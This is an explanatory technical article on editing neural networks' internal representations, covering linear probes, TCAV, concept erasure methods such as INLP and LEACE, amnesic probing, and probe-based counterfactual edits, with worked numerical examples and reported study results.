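# Editing a neural network's internal representations, first to explain models and then to steer them

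## Representations, probes, and what it means to read or write them

Representation editing means changing the numbers that a neural network computes partway through its work, then running the rest of the network on the altered numbers. Researchers took it up around 2018 to explain trained networks. They wanted to know whether a network depends on a particular piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and they could test this directly by changing that information inside the network. Researchers soon used the same edits to correct a network's mistakes or push its behaviour in a chosen direction without retraining it.

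### Cutting a network in two

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list that layer k produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, which many papers call an "activation". This representation is a vector, usually written z, and can have a few hundred entries in a small model or tens of thousands in a large one.

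Cutting the chain just after layer k splits it into two functions. The first, f, turns the input x into z = f(x), and the second, g, turns z into the output y = g(z). In a plain feed-forward network, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, x can affect y only through z. Because g accepts any vector of the right length, a researcher can replace z with an altered vector z' that no real input ever produced and compute g(z').

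*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a driving agent. The agent's input describes the road around it, its output is go or stop, and somewhere in the numbers of z is the information that another car is near.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every word or word-piece of the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to that vector, so that at any depth the stream is, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the sum of the word's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For a language model, z usually means the residual stream after some layer at one position in the text. That makes the cut less clean than in the driving agent, because later layers also draw on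 the other positions. (Elhage and colleagues speak of layers that "read" from the stream and "write" to it. That is traffic inside the network. Reading and writing in the researcher's sense come from outside.)

### Reading

To read a property is to estimate it from z while leaving z alone. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the representation; some older papers call it a "diagnostic classifier". The simplest kind is the linear probe:

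p = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The vector w is a list of weights, one for each entry of z. To compute w·z, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The term b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability.

Training a probe requires examples with known answers. For the driving agent, a researcher runs the trained agent on many road scenes, saves z for each scene, and labels each z with s = 1 if another car was near and s = 0 if not. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)], averaged over the examples. The loss is largest when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. The agent's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained.

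As a simplified example, suppose z has only two entries and training gives w = (3, −1) and b = −1. A scene with z = (1, 0.5) then scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the scene probably contains a car. A scene with z = (0, 0.5) scores −1.5, and σ(−1.5) is about 0.18.

A direction is a vector in the same space as z, along which one measures or changes a property. The weight vector w is an example. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the probe's two classes (w·z + b = 0), and the probe's score depends only on how far z lies along w. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a single direction can represent something like "another car is near". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, treats this hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Linear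 probes work for a wide range of models and concepts, but there are well-documented cases where a model represents something in a curved or otherwise nonlinear form.

Multi-layer probes are meant for those cases. A probe with one hidden layer computes σ(w₂·ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂), where W₁ is a table of weights and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. If "car near" meant that two entries of z had opposite signs, a linear probe could not detect it, because it can only weight the entries and add them. A multi-layer probe could, but it is also a more powerful learner, which creates a problem.

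### Writing

Writing to a representation means replacing z with an altered z' and running the late part on z'. The simplest edit adds a multiple of a direction v, so that z' = z + αv, where α sets the strength. Editing is called steering when the aim is to change what a model does while it runs. Barez and colleagues give two common choices for v, the weight vector of a linear probe and the difference of means. The difference of means is the average z over examples that have the property, minus the average over examples that lack it.

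Suppose the driving agent fails to detect a car and computes z = (0, 0.5). Adding v = (1, 0) gives (1, 0.5), which raises the probe's output from 0.18 to 0.82. This increase follows from the probe's formula, but the agent may still not stop, because g was trained before the probe existed and doesn't use it. If the decision in g depends on the first entry of z, the agent may well behave as if the car were there, but if it depends only on the second entry, the edit changes only the probe's output.

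*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on language models, made the same division, between "reading" and "control", and presented the first as groundwork for the second. But successful reading doesn't always make control possible. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could flag a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) before it had produced a word of the answer, yet steering failed to correct them in all seven models studied. In models above 410 million parameters, the confidence of the model's own output flagged hallucinations about as well as the probes did, or better. The direction from which a concept is easiest to predict (the filter) need not be the one along which representations move when the concept changes (the pattern).

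### Why explainers began to edit

At first, reading a network's representations seemed enough for people who only wanted to understand it. By 2015 researchers were fitting linear classifiers to word vectors to see what grammatical information the vectors held. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which applied the method to the inner layers of image classifiers. Two groups in language research had the same idea independently that year. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, and they blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the model so that measuring the model would not change it. Their probes test whether information about some factor is present in a given part of the model.

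Describing information as "present" in a layer needs some care, because a probe's error depends on how easily a linear classifier can extract that information. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error fell almost steadily with depth, down to 31 percent at the last layer they tested, even though no layer can hold more information about the image than the layer before it. They also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it was trained, when all its weights were still random. The error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across those random layers. A probe could therefore identify the digits almost perfectly from a network that had learned nothing about them and couldn't be using them for anything.

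A good probe score might therefore be due largely to the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this using ELMo, a 2018 language model, and part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary is given a random tag, so that "dog", say, has tag 17 wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these labels, since the experimenters made them up. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word from z and memorising its label.

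| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on real labels and on made-up labels "selectivity." In tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real labels and by more than twenty points on the made-up ones. On a second task, finding which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the made-up labels than on the real ones (93.0 against 92.3). Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 brought the tagging gap back up to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Hewitt and Liang compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

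*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probing needs baselines but objects to using control tasks as one. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best possible model for a control task therefore only memorises each word's label, which makes the task quite unlike language. This is a fair criticism of the baseline's design, but a probe can still score above 90 percent on labels that mean nothing to the model.

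Hewitt and Liang's control used random labels, whereas Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested real properties that the model doesn't need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained one set only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then fitted probes for tense. On their simplest network, which just adds up word vectors, the probe reached 82.2 percent, where guessing gives 50. It reached 82.4 percent on the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data, so whether the model needed tense made no visible difference to the probe's accuracy.

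Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense for the simplest network dropped to about 61 percent, still above chance and still the same for both kinds of training data. Their last experiment used an artificial task in which the network decides whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and a "c" appears at random in half of the strings. The "c" is irrelevant by design, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, though less well when the network was smaller. Networks with spare capacity therefore seem to retain information they don't need.

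A model *encodes* a property if a probe can read it from z, and *uses* the property if the model's output depends on it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a résumé-screening model, which may encode an applicant's gender without using it to compute the score.

The networks in these studies are small and old, but the gap also appears in a more recent language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, which they told to give wrong answers to true-or-false statements. They split its representations into sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network learns by rebuilding each representation from a few active units. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with a truth probe's weight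 vector, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features.

Removing features that both the probe weighted heavily and the model's answer was sensitive to flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Some of the difference arises because the shared features were selected partly for their influence on the answer. The difference also shrinks, to 12.2 against 8.5 percent, when the researchers pick the features on one half of the data and test them on the other. Still, most of the features the probe relied on were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to.

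For some jobs, it is enough that a model's representations encode a piece of information, whether or not the model uses it. Google DeepMind, for example, runs probes on the public versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. The probes only have to classify the prompt correctly, so it doesn't matter whether Gemini's answer depends on what they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes do about as well as a full language model given the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The main problem was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

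An auditor who wants to know whether the résumé screener discriminates, however, learns almost nothing about the score from a probe that finds gender in z. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) argues that a probe may show that information can be extracted, but is no evidence for or against the model's use of it. To get that evidence, the researcher changes the property in z, keeps the rest of z as close as possible to what it was, runs g on the result, and compares the new output with the old one. With the driving agent, that means writing a nearby car into z while the road is empty. If the agent reliably stops across many scenes, its decision depends on something the edit changed. A researcher who runs this test to explain the agent has also steered it.

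## Nudging or erasing a concept to test whether a model uses it

The smallest edit to a representation z moves it an infinitesimal distance along a direction, and the researcher measures how fast the output changes. A much cruder edit deletes a property from z, and the researcher looks at what the model then gets wrong. Neither edit sets the property to a new value, and both need little more than linear probes and a frozen network.

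### Stripes and zebras

Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier labels a picture "zebra". The network's inputs are pixels and it has no output for "striped", so there is no obvious variable to change. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines the concept through examples. The user collects photos of striped things and a second set of random photos, runs both through the network and saves z at some layer. The user then trains a linear probe to tell the two sets of representations apart. The probe's weight vector, which points to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV). The photos need not come from the network's training data, and small sets can be enough. With 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the label "dumbbell" than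 the other concepts they tried.

Let h(z) be the score for "zebra" that the remaining layers compute from z, before the network converts its scores to probabilities. Let v be the CAV, scaled to length one. For a single picture, the sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is the directional derivative

S(z) = lim(ε→0) [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z)·v

The gradient ∇h(z) lists how fast h changes with each entry of z. If ∇h(z) = (2, 1) and v = (0.8, −0.6), then S(z) = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so moving z slightly in the striped direction raises the zebra score. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) summarizes these sensitivities for the whole class with a TCAV score, the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(z) is positive.

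Randomly chosen photos also produce a CAV, which may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random photos. They keep the concept only if a two-sided t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, a "dotted" concept got high scores for zebras but failed this test. "Striped" ranked as the most important concept in every comparison that passed. With 500 runs, though, an average only slightly above 0.5 could also pass, so the test is better for ruling out chance results than for measuring importance.

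The method also revealed associations nobody had trained the networks to recognise, such as a strong link between the concept "female" and the label "apron". To test the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with printed captions, some of which were wrong. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, picked the more important cue only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

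TCAV computes the slope of h at z without applying a finite write, and the slope can be a poor guide to what a larger edit would do. Suppose h rises one for one with the amount of "stripe" in z until that amount reaches 1, then stays flat. A picture at 0.9 has a positive slope, but adding stripe can raise h by at most 0.1. A picture at 1.5 has a slope of zero, although removing all of its stripe would lower h a lot. TCAV also counts only the sign of each slope, so a tiny slope contributes as much as a steep one. A TCAV score of 1.0 for stripes therefore does not mean that the network would fail to recognise a zebra without them.

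Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that the model's "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of worse disease. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV offered no way to do so.

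### Projecting a concept out

Erasure is a finite edit. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the method that most early work used, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a property with two values, it goes like this:

1. Train a linear probe with weight vector w to predict the property from z.
2. Compute the projection matrix P = I − wwᵀ/(w·w), where I is the identity matrix, and replace every z with Pz. This subtracts the part of z that lies along w and leaves the rest alone.
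3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe can't beat always guessing the most common value.

After step 2, w·Pz = 0 for every z, so the old probe gives the same output for every input. The driving agent's probe had w = (3, −1) and b = −1. For the scene with a car, z = (1, 0.5), the projection subtracts 0.25w and gives (0.25, 0.75). The empty scene, z = (0, 0.5), becomes (0.15, 0.45). Both now score −1, which the probe converts to a probability of 0.27.

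The two edited vectors still differ, and a second probe could separate them, so INLP repeats the procedure. In this tiny example, a second projection would reduce both vectors to zero and destroy all the other information they held about the road. Real representations have more dimensions, but each round of INLP still removes one for a two-valued property, and up to k for a property with k values.

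Ravfogel and colleagues built INLP to control what a classifier could take into account, by removing protected attributes such as gender from the representations it used. On a set of word vectors, a linear classifier could initially separate words with male associations from words with female ones perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent after 35 rounds of INLP. Directions learned from data also worked better than hand-picked ones. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", reduced it only to 80.7 percent.

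They also tested INLP on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, using vectors from BERT, a 2018 Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words. INLP reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier got their profession right from 0.184 to 0.095, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

Later in 2020, several of the same researchers used INLP, originally a method for control, to explain models. Tucker and colleagues would later do the reverse, using an explanatory edit to correct agents.

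### What BERT gets wrong without grammar

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues use INLP to erase a property from a model's representations and then measure how much worse the model performs. They first erased grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and passed the result to the linear layer that predicts words. In these experiments the tokens were unmasked, so the input included the word BERT had to predict. This makes the task close to copying, and unedited BERT gets about 94 percent right.

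Almost any damage to a representation can hurt a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If that does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. Erasing part of speech may also delete information that merely correlates with it, such as a word's position in the sentence, so they added a second control called selectivity. They attached a short learned code for the correct label to each erased vector and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage.

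| Property erased | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) | After erasure, labels added back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
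| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut the model's accuracy from 94.12 to 61.92 percent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.65 percent. A probe could read phrase endings with 83.09 percent accuracy, compared with 58.51 percent for always guessing the most common answer, but erasing them barely changed the model's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the damage from erasure (p = 0.87), though six is too few to rule out a moderate one.

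The grammatical-relation result is much weaker evidence. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions was almost as destructive.

Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiments with the target word masked, as in BERT's training task. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 56.98 to 33.28 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.55. The damage was concentrated in function words. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.29 to 16.64 percent, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91 to 34.26. The larger drop for determiners makes sense, because part of speech narrows the options to a few words when the target is a determiner but leaves thousands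 when it is a noun.

The phrase-ending result applies only to the last layer. In the masked experiments, erasing information about phrase endings hurt word prediction most at layer 6 of 12. BERT may therefore use this information in its middle layers and only retain it in later ones, where a probe can still find it.

### Removing as little as possible

INLP needed 264 directions to erase part of speech, a property with 12 values, and it was unclear whether all of them were related to part of speech. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with mean projection, a single projection along the difference of means. In word vectors, mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and disturbed the rest of the space less. Most of INLP's other effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

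A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why erasing one direction can be enough. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean representation. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, and with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score. So if all the classes share a mean, giving every input the score at that mean does at least as well as using the classifier. Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier can beat a constant guess by shifting its weights slightly in the direction of the difference.

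Erasing a two-valued property from linear classifiers therefore only requires removing δ, the difference of means. Many projections do this. The method in the paper, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is the one that changes z least on average. It is a closed-form method, meaning that a formula gives the answer directly, with no repeated training of probes. For a two-valued property the formula reduces to

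z' = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of z vary together. The fraction estimates how strongly z expresses the property, and the formula then subtracts that many copies of δ. The estimate uses the direction Σ⁻¹δ, which is a filter (least-squares regression would use the same weights to predict the property), while the subtraction runs along δ, the pattern.

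A small example shows how LEACE differs from mean projection. Suppose z has two entries that average zero, with variances 3 and 1 and covariance 1. Half of the scenes contain a car, which raises the first entry by 2 on average and leaves the average of the second unchanged. Mean projection replaces (z₁, z₂) with (0, z₂). LEACE replaces it with (z₂, z₂), because the second entry has no linear information about the car but helps predict the first. Both edits give scenes with and without a car the same average z, but the average squared change is 3 for mean projection and 2 for LEACE.

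In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiments on unmasked BERT with all three erasers. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after erasing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead. The unedited model's accuracy is 94.12 percent.

| Eraser | Coarse part of speech | Fine part of speech | Grammatical relation |
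|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 72.95 / 90.21 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 8.74 / 4.67 |
| Mean projection | 86.87 / 94.05 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 79.49 / 93.98 |
| LEACE | 90.18 / 93.95 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 86.82 / 93.71 |

With INLP, random directions did more harm than the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so by the method's own control those two experiments are uninformative. With mean projection and LEACE, the targeted directions did more harm than the random ones every time. Removing coarse part of speech caused a drop of about 21 points with INLP in this rerun (32 in the original), 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The original conclusion that BERT uses part of speech holds up, but most of the original drop seems to come from damage to other information. These figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that repeats gave similar results.

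The choice of eraser also changes which layer seems to matter. *LEACE* reran amnesic probing with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had little effect until layer 8, with its largest effect at layer 11.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same kind of test to two much newer models, the speech models Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. It uses LEACE to test whether they depend on an internal text version of the audio. Erasing text information reduced accuracy to between 0.0 and 0.3 percent on every task. Removing random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only 4.0 points on sorting news by topic and 1.5 on judging sentiment. This is strong evidence that Ultravox needs the text directions for those two tasks. But the sentiment task has only two answers, so a model that had lost only the words should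 still get about half right by guessing. A score near zero suggests that the edited models stopped giving usable answers. On emotion recognition, random erasure also reduced accuracy, so that result should carry little weight.

### What survives a linear erasure

LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the concept from the data used to fit the eraser. Ravfogel and colleagues had already found with INLP that a nonlinear classifier can still recover an erased concept. After they erased gender, a linear classifier predicted it with 49.3 percent accuracy, but a small neural network reached 85.0 percent.

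*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about facial attributes, such as high cheekbones, remained in four vision models' representations of face photographs after erasure with LEACE. It used AUROC, the probability that a random example with the attribute gets a higher score than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the data used to fit the eraser, linear probes scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On photos of new people, they scored between 0.538 and 0.554. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903, so the attributes could still be recovered by combining the representations' entries nonlinearly.

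This is because LEACE equalises only means. In the earlier example, "car near" means that two entries of z have opposite signs, and both entries may average zero whether or not a car is near. The means would then not differ, and LEACE would leave z unchanged. But the quantity |z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂| is negative exactly when the signs are opposite, and a layer of ReLU units can compute it, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The network's next layer can therefore make the property detectable by a linear probe.

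Fel and colleagues trained a vision model, DINOv2, to tell land birds from water birds, using photos in which the background always matched the type of bird. During training, they applied LEACE at layer 9 to stop the model from using the background. A newly trained linear probe for the background scored only 0.59 at that layer, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. The average representations for land and water backgrounds had become equal, but the way the entries varied together still differed. Because the model was trained with the eraser in place, the experiment does not show that the same would happen in a frozen network.

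A network can also make an erased property readable again even when its weights are frozen. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a numerical property of galaxies after a model's first block. Before the erasure, a linear probe explained about 90 percent of the variation in the property, and afterward it explained essentially none. Immediately after the next block's attention step, a probe explained 90.9 percent, compared with 91.2 percent in the unedited model. The paper notes that this result doesn't show whether the model rebuilt the erased representation or formed a different one. Either way, a researcher who erased the property after the first block and saw no change in the output could not conclude that the model didn't use it.

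One response is to erase the property at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The method fits an eraser at the first layer, runs the edited representations through to the second, fits a new eraser there, and so on through the last layer. The paper tested this on language models from 2023, measuring how many bits they needed per byte of text (lower is better). Scrubbing part of speech from the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA raised the figure from 0.62 to 1.96, while random erasure left it at 0.62. An alternative linear eraser raised it to 3.16, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only word frequencies. The size of the measured effect therefore still depends heavily on the eraser, and scrubbing does not remove nonlinear information within each layer.

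Erasure can also fail on cases missing from the fitting data. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) fitted LEACE to remove the identity of 12 languages from language models' representations. Classifiers got much worse at recognising those languages, but their accuracy stayed near 100 percent for six languages left out of the fitting data, including German and Swahili.

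A different problem arises when the erased property is correlated with the model's task. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, the usual treatment. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11 percent of those without. A score that tracks the disease will normally be higher on average for images with tubes, but LEACE makes the average of every linear score the same with and without a tube. After LEACE, a linear score can track the disease only if it also depends on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that, when the tube and the disease are correlated, no edit can hide the tube from linear readers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the disease.

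In practice, LEACE left much of the tube information in place and made collapsed lungs harder to detect. After erasure, a classifier given the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. The AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs, retrained on the erased representations, fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Erasing tube information separately within each diagnosis left about as much of it (0.767) but kept the disease classifier at 0.865. Much of LEACE's damage to that classifier therefore came from removing information about the disease. Amnesic probing could cause the same damage whenever the erased property correlates with the right answer, and the control of removing random directions would not reveal it.

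These limits matter less when the layers after the edit are simple. In the first BERT experiments, only a linear layer followed the edit, so removing linear information removed roughly what that layer could use. After an edit in the middle of a deep network, many nonlinear layers remain. If accuracy drops, that can still show that the model uses something the edit removed, but if it doesn't drop, that is only weak evidence that the model does not use the property.

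Nonlinear erasers exist, but they tend to remove more of the representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions, and it could almost completely remove gender from word vectors. The property was harder to recover when fewer dimensions were kept, the same trade-off that made INLP's results hard to interpret. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, because in the worst case a network could store a property in a form as hard to decode as a cipher.

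## Changing a property with a probe

Erasing part of speech from BERT shows how well the model does without that information, but not what it would predict if the information were different, for example if the representation z marked a noun as a verb. Testing this requires a counterfactual representation z', an edited version of z meant to match what z would have been if one property were different and everything else were the same.

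In 2021 two groups published ways to make such a z' using ordinary probes. One method computes z' in a single step with a formula, while the other adjusts z gradually until the probe's output matches a target.

### Flipping the sign of a property

The formula, AlterRep, comes from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. It starts with m rounds of INLP, the eraser that trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats. Each round produces a weight vector wᵢ, here scaled to length one. The vectors are perpendicular to one another, because INLP removes each direction before training the next probe. Together they span a feature subspace, and every z splits into a part outside that subspace and a part inside it:

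z = z_N + (w₁·z)w₁ + … + (wₘ·z)wₘ

Here z_N is perpendicular to every wᵢ, so it contributes nothing to any probe's score. INLP keeps z_N and discards the rest. AlterRep keeps all the terms, but rescales those inside the subspace by a factor α and makes their signs agree:

z⁺ = z_N + α(|w₁·z|w₁ + … + |wₘ·z|wₘ)

z⁻ = z_N − α(|w₁·z|w₁ + … + |wₘ·z|wₘ)

The first version has the property and the second lacks it. To check this for probe j, take the dot product of wⱼ with z⁺. The z_N term gives zero, and so does every other direction, leaving α|wⱼ·z|. That is positive unless z lay exactly on the probe's boundary, so all m probes classify z⁺ as having the property. The same calculation for z⁻ gives a negative number. (These probes have no constant term b.)

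Suppose z = (−0.5, 0.2, 3) and two probes point along the first two entries. With α = 4, z⁺ is (2, 0.8, 3) and z⁻ is (−2, −0.8, 3). The third entry never changes. With α = 1, AlterRep would flip the signs of the first two entries where needed and keep their sizes. Because α multiplies these entries, a z close to the boundary moves less than one far from it.

### Clause boundaries in BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues tried AlterRep on sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should be "is", to agree with "skater". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause would be more likely to predict "are". If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, editing the missing word's representation to mark it as inside the clause should make "are" more likely, and marking it as outside should make "are"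 less likely.

They trained the probes to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The word "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so a probe can't succeed by recognising the word. They used only past-tense verbs in the training data, to keep visible singular and plural endings out of the subspace. The subspace had 8 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, and α was 4. The researchers edited one layer at a time and measured the wrong verb's share of the total probability given to "is" and "are".

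Probes detected the boundaries with over 90 percent accuracy in every layer after the initial word embeddings, but only edits in layers 5 to 8 of 12 had the predicted effect. Editing layer 7 to encode "inside the clause" raised the probability of error by 14 percentage points. Editing it to encode "outside the clause" lowered that probability by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error. BERT already got 95 percent of these sentences right, so it had little room to improve. On the sentences BERT originally got wrong, the "outside the clause" edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points and, in the best case, switched BERT to the correct verb about 30 percent of the time.

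In BERT-base, the edits made no significant difference in control sentences where the boundary shouldn't matter, either because there was no relative clause or because the two nouns had the same number. Edits in ten random subspaces of the same size produced only small changes that matched none of the predictions. Very large edits (α = 8) did cause damage, raising errors in the control sentences too. Random edits had stronger effects in smaller versions of BERT, which makes those models' results harder to interpret, and the two-layer version showed none of the predicted effects.

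Probes trained on one kind of relative clause also changed BERT's predictions in sentences with another kind, though less strongly, which suggests that part of the boundary representation is shared. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) later looked for similar sharing in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. It studied sentences in which a word appears away from its usual position, as in "the book that my cousin likes", where "book" is the object of "likes" but comes before it. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), the study found evidence for one representation shared across seven such constructions, with stronger effects when both sentences had animate subjects or both had inanimate ones. Its method, distributed alignment search, selects a direction for its effect on the model's output, whereas AlterRep selects directions that predict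 the property.

### Gradient descent on the representation

Training a probe means holding z fixed and adjusting the probe's weights to reduce its loss. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, reverse the roles. They hold the trained probe fixed and adjust z:

1. Copy z into z' and choose the value s that the probe should output.
2. Compute the probe's loss L on z', with s as the correct answer.
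3. Replace z' with z' − η∇L, where ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each entry of z' and η is the step size.
4. Repeat until the loss stops falling, then run the remaining layers on z'.

For a linear probe with a logistic output, the gradient is easy to work out. Write t = w·z' + b and p = σ(t), and let L be the cross-entropy loss used to train the probe. The chain rule multiplies three factors. The loss changes with p at the rate (p − s)/(p(1 − p)), p changes with t at the rate p(1 − p), and t changes with z' at the rate w. The factors p(1 − p) cancel, leaving

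∇L = (p − s)w

so each step is

z' ← z' + η(s − p)w

The bracketed term is a single number, so every step lies along w. For example, with w = (2, 1), b = 0 and z = (−1, 0), p starts at 0.12. If the target s is 1 and the step size is 0.5, the first step adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.12) × (2, 1) = (0.88, 0.44) to z.

| | z' | w·z' | Probe's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| After one step | (−0.12, 0.44) | 0.20 | 0.55 |
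| After two steps | (0.33, 0.67) | 1.33 | 0.79 |

The second step is about half as long as the first, because the probe's output is already closer to the target. After any number of steps, the result has the form z + cw. AlterRep with a single probe also produces a vector of this form, so for one linear probe the two methods differ only in how far they move z along w. Both carry the risk that w is a poor direction for changing what the model does.

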